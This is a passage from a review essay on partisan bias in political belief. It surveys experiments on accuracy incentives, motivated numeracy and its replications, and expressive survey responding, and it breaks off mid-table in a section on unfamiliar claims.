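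Across four experiments with 3,364 Americans, Rathje and colleagues showed each person 16 headlines, half of them true, with a picture and a source as they would appear on Facebook. In an earlier test, half of the headlines had been more believable to Democrats and the other half to Republicans. One false headline that suited Democrats claimed that the White House chef had quit because Trump had eaten only fast food for six months. Some participants could earn a dollar for judging at least 15 headlines correctly, or 50 cents for at least 13.

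In the first experiment, with 462 people, participants who could earn the bonus got 11.0 headlines right on average, and the others got 10.4. Partisan bias, scored by subtraction, fell 31%, from 1.91 to 1.31. Most of the change came from true headlines that suited the other party. People called 38% of those true without the bonus and 52% with it. The bonus had no significant effect on how many false headlines they accepted when the headlines suited their own party.

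The other experiments showed the same pattern. When Rathje and colleagues pooled the data, they found that the bonus had raised belief in all eight true headlines and hadn't lowered belief in any of the eight false ones. So the money mainly made people less likely to reject inconvenient truths. This is hard to explain if Republicans accepted flattering falsehoods to serve an identity goal, because a reward for accuracy should then have made them accept fewer. Perhaps they sincerely believed the falsehoods and had no information that would have changed their minds, or perhaps a dollar was too small a reward.

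The sources may also have helped, as they can in many studies of fake news. A Republican who wanted the bonus could score better just by trusting outlets such as the Associated Press more than she usually does. Rathje and colleagues removed the sources for half of the 921 participants in their third experiment. The bonus seemed to have a smaller effect without the sources, but the experiment was too small to show whether that difference was real.

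The second experiment, with 998 people, also tried to strengthen the opposing motive. Some participants earned money for predicting which headlines members of their own party would like. People do roughly the same on social media when they hope for likes. Another group could earn both this bonus and the one for accuracy. The maximum score for truth discernment was 8.

| What participants could earn money for | Truth discernment | Difference from the group with no bonus |
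|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.02 | – |
| Accuracy | 3.01 | Significant |
| Predicting what their party would like | 1.78 | Not significant |
| Both | 2.42 | Not significant |

The group that earned money only for accuracy also did significantly better than the group with both bonuses and the group that only predicted their party's tastes. The fall from 2.02 to 1.78 could be chance on its own. But when Rathje and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had to think about their party's tastes did significantly worse than people who didn't. Thinking about what one's friends would like seems to get in the way of judging what is true.

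Van Bavel and Pereira's formula predicts that people will accept more congenial claims and fewer uncongenial ones when belonging matters more to them. The experiment didn't show this. The people who predicted their party's tastes were more willing to share congenial news, true or false, but they weren't any more biased in what they called true. Their partisan bias was 1.76, compared with 1.72 in the group with no bonus. The experiment may not have been a fair test of the formula, though, because the bonus rewarded correct guesses about other people's reactions, and someone can guess those without caring more about pleasing anybody.

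Bias in the accuracy group was 1.26, 27% lower than with no bonus. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the overall effect of the accuracy bonus on bias was significant in this experiment and in the other three.

People offered the bonus may only have been guessing what fact-checkers would say. To test this, the fourth experiment gave 983 people either the bonus, no bonus, or a short text about how much people value accuracy, together with a promise of feedback on their answers. The text raised acceptance of uncongenial true headlines from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% for the bonus. Since the text gave people no financial reason to fake an answer, the bonus probably changed some real judgements too.

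The experiments don't show that motives cause 30% of partisan bias and knowledge causes the other 70%. The share due to motives could be larger, because a dollar may be too little to outweigh a strong motive. It could also be smaller, because people who could earn the bonus spent slightly longer on each headline. Part of the gain may therefore have come from taking more care, which would help even someone with no party loyalty. Stein and colleagues found that partisans remained biased about unfamiliar statements even when paid, which is consistent with either possibility.

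Rathje and colleagues make a similar point about the accuracy gap between American liberals and conservatives, which many people attribute to conservatives' news sources. Without a bonus, liberals got 10.9 of 16 headlines right and conservatives got 9.3. With the bonus, conservatives got 10.1, closing about half of the gap. This comparison slightly overstates the narrowing, because it sets conservatives who could earn money against liberals who couldn't, and the bonus also helped liberals, though less. Still, ignorance evidently didn't cause all of the conservatives' errors.

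### Loyalty, values and stereotypes

Rathje and colleagues changed how much people wanted to be accurate, and Pereira and colleagues tried to find out what people want besides accuracy. In three experiments, 1,420 Americans read news stories about Democrats or Republicans upholding or undermining people's values.

A Democrat who reads that Republican senators have saved a forest should be glad to believe it if she mainly wants her values to win, but the news is unwelcome if she mainly wants Democrats to look better than Republicans. Pereira and colleagues found that members of both parties were readier to believe that their own side had upheld values, or that the other side had undermined them, as the second motive predicts.

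This is decent evidence that loyalty matters more than values, but weaker evidence that it matters more than knowledge. Most partisans already think their own side behaves better, so a story about its good behaviour would seem more likely to them even if they had no wish for it to be true. Pereira and colleagues concluded that identity explained their results better than stereotypes did, but their participants were real Democrats and Republicans, who already had different expectations about each party. They also found that Republicans were more inclined to believe and share false stories that had nothing to do with politics. Such stories flatter neither party, so the wish to look good can't explain that difference.

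### Does party matter more than truth?

Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024), in *When politics trumps truth*, compared the effect of partisan bias with the effect of truth. Before the 2020 American election, they asked supporters and opponents of Trump to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely real and fake headlines were to be true. They first explored the answers of about 630 people, then wrote down their predictions and tested them on about 1,100 others.

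In the second sample, people rated real headlines 0.51 points more believable than fake ones, and headlines that suited them 1.17 points more believable than headlines that didn't. So they found fake headlines that suited them more believable than real headlines that didn't. In the first sample, this was true even of the most outlandish fakes. The fake headlines included one about Trump beating a chess grandmaster and another about him attending orgies dressed as the pope.

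Earlier research suggested the opposite. Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* mentions a 2021 review in which truth had more than four times the effect of party. Geoffrey Cohen, the senior researcher on the Stanford team, attributes the different results to method. His team invented its fake headlines, while earlier researchers used existing ones. It also hid the sources and told participants that the study was about memory and communication.

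The general claim that party outweighs truth is also too strong because the result depends heavily on which fake headlines the researchers choose. Schwalbe and colleagues wrote some fakes to be plausible and others to be absurd. In their first sample, real headlines scored 0.84 points higher than the absurd fakes but only 0.14 higher than the plausible ones. Being congenial raised a headline's score by 1.10 points on average. A researcher who used only the absurd fakes would therefore report that party mattered about 1.3 times as much as truth, and one who used only the plausible fakes would report nearly eight times as much. I don't know of any natural mix of headlines that would make one of these ratios the correct one.

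The invented headlines are more useful for separating motives from knowledge, because nobody could have already read about a chess match that never happened. In the second sample, the gap between congenial and uncongenial headlines was 1.07 points for fake headlines and 1.27 for real ones, so having already seen a story in friendly news can't explain most of the bias. The larger gap for real headlines matches Rathje and colleagues' finding that partisans err mainly by rejecting truths that suit the other side.

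Broader differences in knowledge could still be responsible. Someone whose usual news presents Trump as brilliant has a sincere reason to find the chess headline plausible. A one-sided media diet was one of the strongest predictors of bias, along with extreme views about Trump and the belief that one's own side is more objective. Partisans may choose one-sided news because of their loyalties, or become loyal because of the news they see, and a single survey can't show which.

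### How unbiased people can look biased

Many experiments that seem to show motivated reasoning would give the same results if people had no political motives. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) make this argument about two common designs in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. In Outcome Switching, everyone reads about the same study, but the experimenters tell some people that its conclusion was congenial and others that it was uncongenial. In Party Cues, everyone reads the same information, but the experimenters vary which party endorses it.

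For either design to work, changing the conclusion or the endorsement must affect people's judgements only through their political motives. Statisticians call this the excludability assumption. Tappin and colleagues argue that it often fails, because the change also affects other things a reasonable person would consider.

Imagine two people with no political loyalties. From what she has read, Anna thinks it 80% likely that a certain gun law cuts crime. Ben has read different things and thinks it 20% likely. Both must judge whether a new study of the law is sound. Suppose that half of all such studies are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest are right only half the time. If the new study finds that the law cuts crime, then by Bayes's theorem Anna should think the study 60% likely to be sound, and Ben 34%. If it finds that the law does not cut crime, the two numbers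 swap.

If an experimenter switched the study's conclusion, Anna and Ben would each praise the version they agreed with and find fault with the other version. This looks just like Kahan's identity-protective cognition, but neither of them is protecting a group identity. A careful reader would trust the study equally whichever way it came out only if they had no other information about gun laws.

This objection is much weaker against the experiments with random teams and bonuses. Being randomly assigned to Team Spain gives people no new evidence about Spain, unless they take the sham quiz seriously, and a bonus gives them no new evidence about the headlines.

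### Trusting one's own side

Another problem with Party Cues experiments is that a party's endorsement may be good evidence. In *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024), a philosopher argues that people who care only about the truth could still trust their own side more. On this account, people judge a source by its competence (how likely it is to be right) and its benevolence (whether it has their interests at heart), and sharing a party can be a sign of both.

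A voter who wants universal healthcare may not be able to tell whether a plan to fund prescription drugs would work. She can reasonably listen to an expert from her own party, because the expert shares her idea of what a good plan should achieve. Members of a group may also know things that outsiders don't. For example, a legislator from a working-class town knows what people there need. And the more heated an issue becomes, the more reason the other side has to mislead the voter. A voter who wants to be accurate should therefore distrust opponents most on the most polarised questions, where the identity account also predicts the most bias.

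The argument is strongest for questions that depend on values. It is much weaker for questions such as whether Trump's inauguration crowd was bigger than Obama's, because a party's values don't help its supporters count people. Critics also point out that politicians can exploit their supporters' trust.

Woodard, another critic, objects that people often take their views from their party. Woodard cites data on people whose party and position on an issue had stopped matching. In 53% of cases they changed their position to fit the party, and in only 28% they changed party to fit the position. If a voter got her opinions on healthcare from her party, the party's agreement with her is no sign that it has good judgement.

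People prefer help from their own side even in recognising unfamiliar shapes, a task unrelated to politics. The philosopher replies that participants may expect people who share their values to take a trivial task more seriously, or to be less likely to deceive them. This explanation seems strained, but an experiment on another non-political task suggests that people can sincerely distrust the other side.

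Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, had 3,206 Americans rate the truth of ten non-political headlines, such as a cardiologist's warning against the keto diet. After each one, participants saw a rating from another person, whom the researchers described as a Biden or Trump voter, and could then change their own. The other person's rating always matched the fact-checkers' average, so everyone would have done best to copy it. The researchers offered some people up to one cent for the final rating and others up to ten dollars.

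Democrats paid less attention to ratings from Trump voters than to the same ratings from Biden voters, while Republicans treated the two alike. A ten-dollar incentive made no significant difference, which suggests that Democrats did not merely dislike agreeing with Trump voters. Zhang and Rand found that Democrats believed their own side was better at the task, although the Republicans in the earlier sample had been marginally more accurate. Democrats gave the same answer when ten dollars depended on it, but they revised it substantially after seeing results that suggested Republicans were competent.

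So these Democrats were acting reasonably on a false belief. But "our side is better at spotting false news" is a belief they would like to be true, and the experiment doesn't show how they came to hold it. They may have wanted to think well of Democrats, or they may have read a lot of news about Republicans sharing false stories. Zhang and Rand's result shows that a bias can be sincere and fairly easy to correct, whatever its origin.

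### Changing the order of the evidence

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found a way to test for motives without knowing what people had read before. Someone who only wants the truth should end up with the same belief whatever order she learns things in. But someone who wants her party to be right, and knows it supports a ballot proposition, may go easy on the arguments in favour and look for holes in those against. If she reads the arguments before she knows her party's position, she has no reason to do this. So among people with this motive, the endorsement should have a bigger effect when it comes first.

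In their first experiment, Little and Nunnari used real endorsements of recent American ballot propositions and randomised the order in which participants saw endorsements and arguments. An endorsement from a participant's own party changed voting intentions more than twice as much as an argument in favour did, but it had no more effect when it came first. Participants also rated arguments that matched their party's endorsement as more persuasive. Little and Nunnari point out that people who sincerely believe their party supports better policies would do the same, though many researchers would have taken these ratings as a sign of motivated reasoning.

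In their second experiment, Little and Nunnari left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people who argued in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people who argued against. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start. Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is rarer than most researchers believe, and that it may arise mainly when people are arguing.

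That conclusion is limited because they chose propositions with supporters and opponents in both parties, so people could probably take either side without seeming disloyal. An endorsement might distort people's reading of the arguments more on an issue that has become a test of loyalty. But most policies aren't loyalty tests, and for them a party's endorsement may just be a convenient substitute for information. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) supports this with two large experiments in which giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party endorsements.

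### What each design establishes

| Design | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing real partisans (Gawronski and colleagues, Schwalbe and colleagues) | Partisan bias is large and extends to invented stories | Whether motives or knowledge cause it |
| Varying which party did something (Pereira and colleagues) | People favour stories that make their party look good, even over their values | Whether they sincerely expect their party to behave better |
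| Assigning teams at random (Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski) | An identity can lower the threshold for congenial claims when knowledge is equal | How much this matters in real parties, and whether the answers are sincere |
| Paying for accuracy (Rathje and colleagues) | Partisans reject some uncongenial truths that they could have recognised | Why they go on accepting congenial falsehoods |
| Switching a study's conclusion or endorser (the designs that Tappin and colleagues criticise) | People give more credit to evidence that suits their side | Whether they have good reasons to |
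| Raising the stakes on advice (Zhang and Rand) | Distrust of the other side can be an honest mistake | Where the mistake came from |
| Changing the order of information (Little and Nunnari) | Arguing for a side distorts judgement, while an ordinary party endorsement needn't | Whether endorsements distort judgement on tests of loyalty |

Neither explanation accounts for all of these results. If partisans differed only in what they knew, random teams and small bonuses would have made no difference. If only motives mattered, Zhang and Rand's Democrats would have paid more attention to Republicans when ten dollars depended on it. The evidence that motives matter is weaker for belief in false claims that suit one's own side than for partisan bias in general. It comes mostly from Team Spain and Team Greece, because the bonuses in Rathje and colleagues' experiments changed what people thought of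 true headlines but not false ones. Researchers could learn more by paying members of Team Spain for correct answers. If the bias disappeared, participants had probably been showing support for their team, and if it persisted, they had probably come to believe what they said about Spain.

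## Does skill at reasoning protect members from their group's errors?

Kahan predicts that people who reason well will make more of their group's errors on questions that have become tests of loyalty. If a false belief about gun laws does a person no harm but a disloyal one may lose her friends, a skilled reasoner has good reason to use her skill to defend the group's view. She will spot the flaw in an unwelcome study that a less able member would miss. If Kahan is right, the ablest members of opposed groups should be the most divided, and teaching people to reason better could divide them further. However, partisans recognised more inconvenient truths when Rathje and colleagues paid them for accuracy, so some of their errors came from not trying. People who reason well might make fewer errors of this kind, since they usually try harder.

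### The skin cream and the handgun ban

To test this, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, used nine short problems to measure the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their skill with numbers and habit of using them carefully. They then gave the participants a problem that is easy to get wrong. Some participants read about a trial of a new skin-rash cream and saw how many patients had got better or worse.

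| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 ÷ 298 = 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 107 ÷ 128 = 84% |

Participants saw only the counts, not the last column, and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. According to these figures the cream did harm, because a smaller share of the patients who used it improved. Kahan and colleagues picked the numbers so that two shortcuts someone in a hurry might take would wrongly suggest that the cream works. One is to notice that about three times as many cream users improved as got worse. The other is to notice that more than twice as many patients improved with the cream as without it, which ignores that many more patients used the cream.

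Other participants saw the same four numbers with new labels. The patients became cities, the cream became a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns showed how many cities had seen crime fall or rise. The researchers swapped the column headings to make one version in which the ban cut crime and another in which it increased crime. They made two versions of the cream table in the same way, and each person saw only one of the four versions.

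If the headings make it look at first as if the ban cut crime, a liberal Democrat likes that answer and can stop there. A conservative Republican dislikes it, so she has a reason to check, and if she is good with numbers she will work out the percentages and find that the ban increased crime. When the headings are switched, the Democrat has the reason to check.

Across all four versions, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than chance. On the cream problem, politics made no meaningful difference and numeracy helped a lot. About 75% of the people in the top tenth for numeracy got the cream problem right, but only 57% got the gun problem right. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to read the gun data correctly when the right answer suited their side than when it didn't. Among less numerate partisans, the gap was 25 points.

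Kahan and colleagues also estimated how much numeracy helped each side. The figures below compare someone who solved seven of the nine numeracy problems with someone of the same politics who solved three.

| | Gain when the right answer suited them | Gain when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 points (± 20) | 11 points (± 20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 points (± 16) | 3 points (± 16) |

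None of these estimates is negative, so even in the experiment that made the idea famous, skill didn't make people worse at reading the data. The numerate partisans were further apart because their skill helped them read welcome results but did little to help them read unwelcome ones.

The result was also less certain than its fame suggests. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16. If the true difference were exactly 20, a new study of the same size would fail to detect it about three times in ten. Kahan and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that people were 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer was that the ban increased crime than when it was that the ban reduced crime, after allowing for politics and numeracy. They suggested that many participants, whatever their politics, expected such a ban to fail. If so, that expectation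 affected answers about as much as politics did among the less numerate.

### Cognitive reflection

Kahan had already reported a similar pattern with a different skill. The Cognitive Reflection Test is meant to measure whether people stop to check their first thought, using questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

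In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) found that the people who scored highest on the Cognitive Reflection Test were the most likely to judge evidence by whether it suited their politics. Some participants read that people who accept climate change score higher on the test, and others read that people who doubt climate change do. They then judged whether the test was a good measure of open-mindedness. Kahan thought that careless readers might not notice which side the evidence favoured. Liberals and conservatives did equally well on the test, which counts against the idea that conservatives are less reflective.

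Tappin and colleagues' objection to such designs applies here. The reflective participants may have been more loyal to their group, or they may just have been better at applying what they already believed about the climate.

### The replications

Other researchers soon tried to repeat the numeracy experiment. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people's politics affected how they read the data, but did not find a stronger effect among numerate people. A guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), discussed whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Ellen Peters, another of the original researchers, argued that the effect would show up only in a large sample that represented ordinary Americans.

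Larger studies did not consistently find that numeracy increases political bias. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 Western Europeans a version of the task about immigration. They again found bias, but highly numerate people were no more divided than others. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the original experiment with 3,000 people. Some later researchers call the results mixed and others call them a failure to replicate, but numeracy did not consistently increase the partisan gap. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, asked 1,114 people questions about masks, lockdowns and vaccines. Democrats and Republicans read the data equally well, so there was no partisan bias for numeracy to increase.

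The best test so far is by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel designed to represent the American population, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel would resolve the complaint about samples. Each participant got a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with the same numbers Kahan and colleagues used.

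Participants showed a bias of 9.3 percentage points toward reading the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them almost equally either way. On the scale Stagnaro and colleagues used, the link between numeracy and a correct answer was 0.111 when the answer suited them and 0.110 when it didn't. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half showed a bias of 19 points and the more numerate half only 2. Kahan found the opposite, though this result could be chance. Only the tax question leaned toward Kahan's finding, and that could be chance too.

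Stagnaro and colleagues also asked people's opinions beforehand, to see whether the bias came from politics or from what people already believed about the policy. Political alignment still made a difference of about 8 points after they allowed for prior beliefs, and prior beliefs made a difference of another 6. This is some evidence that partisans' bias goes beyond differences in knowledge, though a single question can't capture everything a person knows about gun laws.

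Yu and Opfer (2024) reached a different conclusion about prior beliefs in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*. Among 1,000 Americans recruited online, numeracy did not increase the effect of politics. In an unplanned analysis, though, numerate people did better only when the data agreed with their earlier opinion. The same pattern appeared with data about the skin cream. Since political parties don't take positions on skin cream, Yu and Opfer concluded that people were protecting their beliefs rather than their political identity.

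Their data are odd. More numerate participants did worse whenever the right answer was that the cream or the ban reduced the problem, and motivated reasoning would not explain that result for a rash. Politics also predicted opinions about gun control only weakly in this sample. For these reasons, Stagnaro and colleagues' results deserve more weight.

Stagnaro and colleagues cite ten attempts to reproduce the original pattern. One independent team succeeded, in Australia, while three attempts had mixed results and six failed. That is weak support for such a widely repeated claim, especially since the successful study was not among the largest and most representative.

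The most recent study, *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025), looked at the problem's difficulty instead of the reader's ability. British participants saw a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. As in earlier studies, people did better when the right answer fitted their ideology. A written explanation of how to do the calculation reduced this bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. People seem fairly willing to accept an unwelcome answer when they don't have to work it out.

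Participants in all these experiments only had to say what a table showed. A conservative could correctly report that the ban cut crime in these made-up cities and still believe that real bans don't. Skill might matter more later, when people decide whether to trust a study.

### Lazy or biased?

In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand gave 3,446 Americans the Cognitive Reflection Test and asked them to judge real and fake political headlines. More reflective people were better at telling the two apart, even when the headlines favoured their own party. Participants in general were also better at telling real from fake when the headlines favoured their party. Pennycook and Rand concluded that people fall for fake news mostly because they don't stop to think, and not because their reasoning favours their party.

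The evidence that readers are "lazy" is good, but it doesn't show that they are "not biased." Suppose one reader, Carla, thinks carefully and another, Dan, doesn't.

| Share of headlines accepted | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial, true | 80% | 70% |
| Congenial, false | 30% | 50% |
| Uncongenial, true | 60% | 50% |
| Uncongenial, false | 10% | 30% |

Carla's acceptance rate is 50 percentage points higher for true headlines than for false ones, whichever party the headlines favour. Dan's is only 20 points higher, so Carla is much better at telling true from false. Yet both accept headlines that favour their own party 20 points more often than headlines that favour the other, so her careful thinking has not reduced her bias.

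People who reason well seem to make fewer errors, but their errors still tend to favor their own side. Stagnaro and colleagues found that numerate people on both sides were more accurate but no less biased. (Rand worked on both studies, so the two results aren't fully independent.) *Motivated reasoning about climate change* similarly reports that numerate people were less biased in absolute terms but just as inclined to err in the direction of their own attitudes. Both results fit Gawronski and colleagues' finding that discernment and bias are unrelated.

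### How both patterns could hold

Reflection could still help with one task and divide people on another, because people use it differently in each. To judge a headline, a reader mainly has to compare it with what she already knows. Readers of either party can see after a moment's thought that a story about Trump attending orgies dressed as the pope is implausible. With Kahan's table, the first impression is wrong and correcting it takes effort, so a reader who likes that impression has little reason to keep thinking. When judging whether a study is any good, a skilled reader can find a flaw if she wants to, since nearly every study has one.

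On this view, Kahan and Pennycook disagree less than their slogans suggest. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* argues that in Kahan's explanation, motives affect whether people reason but do not distort the reasoning itself. His numerate partisans do the arithmetic correctly when they do it at all. They make errors by stopping early when they like the answer, so their laziness depends on which side the answer favors.

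This would explain why both patterns might exist, but only the benefit of reflection has much evidence. The numeracy experiment, once the strongest evidence that skill increases division, has mostly failed to replicate. The 2013 experiment remains as evidence for that claim, but it is open to Tappin and colleagues' objection.

Kahan's claim that skill at reasoning doesn't reliably remove partisan bias still holds. But his claim that the most skilled partisans are the most biased does not, at least for reading data. This removes the main reason to fear that better education in statistics would backfire. Members of either party who are good with numbers are more likely than those who aren't to see what a table shows when the result is unwelcome.

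Kahan can still cite surveys in which the Americans who know most about science are the most divided over climate change and nuclear power. Stagnaro and colleagues' results don't contradict those surveys, but they weaken his explanation of them. People who know a lot about science may also follow politics more closely, and so know their party's position on climate change better. That would divide them even if they never used their reasoning skill to defend that position.

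## Do people believe these claims or only say them?

People who know their party's position can repeat it without believing it. After Trump's inauguration in 2017, Schaffner and Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at his inauguration and Obama's and asked which crowd was larger. Although the difference was obvious, about 15% of Republicans picked the smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats.

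Some of those Republicans may have clicked carelessly, but carelessness should be about as common among Democrats. So roughly one Republican in nine probably gave an answer they could see was false. Most other Republicans gave the unwelcome answer without any reward.

This method works only for claims that nobody could sincerely believe, and few political claims are that implausible. Shino, Smith and Uribe looked for insincere answers by checking them against official records. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, the researchers asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted. A sizeable share of the Republicans whose records showed that they usually voted by mail said that they usually voted in person.

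### Lying, or guessing in the party's favour

Political scientists use the term expressive responding for survey answers that are more partisan than what people actually perceive. They have two theories of how it happens. Under the misreporting theory, people knowingly give a false answer to support their party, much as fans insist that their team is the best. Under the congenial inference theory, people work out an answer on the spot and settle for one that suits their side, without lying.

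Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, illustrates the difference with an imaginary Republican called Roy, who takes a survey in 2024, when Joe Biden is president. Roy thinks Biden is doing a bad job, though his own experience suggests that the economy is doing well. If Roy is misreporting, he thinks unemployment is low but says it is high to show his disapproval of Biden. If he is making a congenial inference, he has no figure in mind and assumes unemployment must be high because he thinks Biden is a bad president. With more care, he might have remembered that his sister easily found work after losing her job.

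Either way, Roy's answer is more partisan than the information he has. But if he is lying, he still knows the truth and can use it when he votes or decides whether to change jobs. If he is guessing, he will probably guess the same way when a friend asks him about the economy, so the survey measured a judgement he makes in real life.

### The first payment experiments

To separate what people believe from what they say, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, wrote down a formula for survey answers. It resembles Van Bavel and Pereira's formula for beliefs, except that the person's belief stays fixed and only her answer can change:

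value of an answer = (1 + I) × p + c × e

Here p is how likely she thinks the answer is to be correct, and I is the payment for a correct answer. The number c is how much she enjoys cheering for her party, and e is 1 if the answer makes the party look good and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a Democrat must choose between two answers and thinks the one that flatters Democrats is only 30% likely to be correct. She values being correct at 1 and cheering for her party, by giving the flattering answer, at c. Without payment, the flattering answer is worth 0.3 + c to her and the other is worth 0.7, so she cheers if c is above 0.4. If researchers pay her 1 for a correct answer, the values become 0.6 + c and 1.4, and she cheers only if c is above 0.8. But if she thinks the two answers are equally likely to be correct, cheering doesn't reduce her chance of earning the money, so she will give the flattering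 answer however much the researchers offer.

A partisan gap that remains when people are paid for correct answers can have three causes. The parties may sincerely disagree, some people may enjoy cheering for their party more than they want the money, or people may cheer because they don't know the right answer.

Bullock and colleagues first tested the effect of paying for correct answers in October 2008, with 419 Democrats and Republicans. Everyone had 20 seconds to answer each factual question, on subjects such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under George W. Bush. Some participants earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate with each correct answer. On the eight questions where the parties clearly differed, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was 11.8% of the scale without the draw and 5.3% with it, a fall of 55%. Bullock and colleagues estimated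 that each correct answer was worth about 17 cents, so many people evidently placed little value on giving answers that favored their party.

In 2012 they ran a second experiment on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They offered participants between 10 cents and a dollar for a correct answer, and some a smaller sum for answering "don't know".

| What participants could earn extra money for | Gap between the parties, as a share of the scale |
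|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.5% |
| Correct answers | 5.8% |
| Correct answers and "don't know" | 2.8% |

In the group that was also paid for answering "don't know", 48% of answers were "don't know", although that paid only a fifth to a third as much as a correct answer. Bullock and colleagues concluded that at least half of the partisan gap that remained when only correct answers were paid came from people who knew that they didn't know the answer.

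That conclusion depends heavily on how they scored the answers. They placed every "don't know" at the same point on the scale for both parties, so those answers could not add to the gap. If the other 52% of answers were as partisan as those in the group paid only for correct answers, the gap would fall from 5.8% to 3.0%, almost the result they got. The experiment is good evidence that many partisans were unsure, but weak evidence that the unsure ones had been cheering for their party, because a Democrat can sincerely suspect that unemployment soared under Bush and still prefer a certain payment to a gamble.

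Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, got similar results from nationally representative surveys in 2004 and 2008. They asked about facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and paid some people one or two dollars for each correct answer. They measured bias by subtracting the share of answers that erred against a person's party from the share that erred in its favour. The bias was 11.5 points without payment (39.6% − 28.1%) and 6.1 points with payment (34.8% − 28.7%).

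In the 2008 survey, some people got no money but read a message saying it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. Bias was 9.9 points with neither money nor message, 3.8 points with money and 3.4 points with the message. Each group had only about 200 to 250 people, so these figures are rough, but the message seems to have worked about as well as the money. The message might have made liars more honest or careless people more careful, and Prior and colleagues don't claim to know which.

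When people were offered neither money nor the message, those who knew more about politics gave more biased answers. With either one, that pattern disappeared. This suggests that the best-informed Americans may look the most divided in surveys, as they do on climate change, partly because they are quicker to see which answer suits their side. The pattern may not carry over from economic statistics to climate science, but if it does, it would explain the division without assuming that knowledge distorts what people believe.

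Prior and colleagues also mentioned President Bush by name in half of the 2008 questionnaires. Bias was slightly higher in those questionnaires, and the money and the message had about half as much effect, but both differences could be due to chance.

### Two decades of studies

Payment does not always work as well as it did in these experiments. For a review in the American Political Science Review (2026), Graham obtained the raw data from 44 American studies, with about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people, and scored them the same way. Without treatment, the average Democrat and the average Republican were 19% of the scale apart. When researchers used a technique to reduce expressive responding, the gap was 14%, about a quarter smaller.

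| Technique | How it works | Fall in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | People earn money for correct answers | About 6 points, or a third |
| Request or pledge | Researchers ask people to be honest or accurate | About 2 points |
| The unasked question | People first get to say what they may really want to say | About 2 points, but inconsistent |
| List experiment | People report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones | No clear change |

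People may use a survey question to express an opinion that the survey didn't ask about. For example, a diner who hated the food may say that the service was terrible too, but rate the service more fairly if the survey also asks about the food.

Payment may look more effective than the other techniques partly because people who want the money can look up the answers or say what they think the researchers believe. The amount seems to matter little, since neither of the two experiments that varied it found convincing evidence that larger sums reduce bias more.

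Both theories of expressive responding predict that strong partisans should do more of it, because they have more to cheer for and a stronger motive to guess in their party's favour. Graham found no clear sign of this. The techniques reduced the gap by 17% among people who only leaned towards a party, 27% among weak partisans and 21% among strong partisans. The techniques also worked no better on people with more education, who should find it easier to tell which answer helps their side.

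This is hard for the social-identity account to explain, because people who cheer to express an identity should cheer more when that identity matters more to them. One possible defence is that strong partisans enjoy cheering so much that a dollar doesn't stop them. In Bullock and colleagues' formula, such a person has a very high c and gives the party's answer with or without the payment, so researchers would mistake her cheering for sincere belief. That could be true, but it makes the theory harder to test.

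Researchers had chosen many of these questions because they expected bias, but questions that got high answers from Democrats usually got high answers from Republicans too. The correlation was 0.81 before any treatment and 0.86 after it.

There is less evidence on whether people are lying or guessing. Peterson and Iyengar let participants choose information to help them answer, and found that payment didn't change what they chose. If unpaid partisans had been sincerely reasoning their way to answers they liked, payment might have led them to different sources. Graham thinks some people misreport their beliefs, as the crowd photographs suggest, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

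### Claims that people haven't heard before

Most of these studies asked about published statistics or stories already in the news, but people often see a false claim before any fact-checker has checked it. Stein and colleagues therefore took 20 academic journal findings that few people would know and turned each into a tweet-length message. They changed half of the messages to contradict the findings.

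In the first of three experiments, 350 people judged the messages. Half got a flat fee, and the other half could also gain 10 cents for each correct judgement and lose 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Share of messages that people called true | Flat fee | Paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
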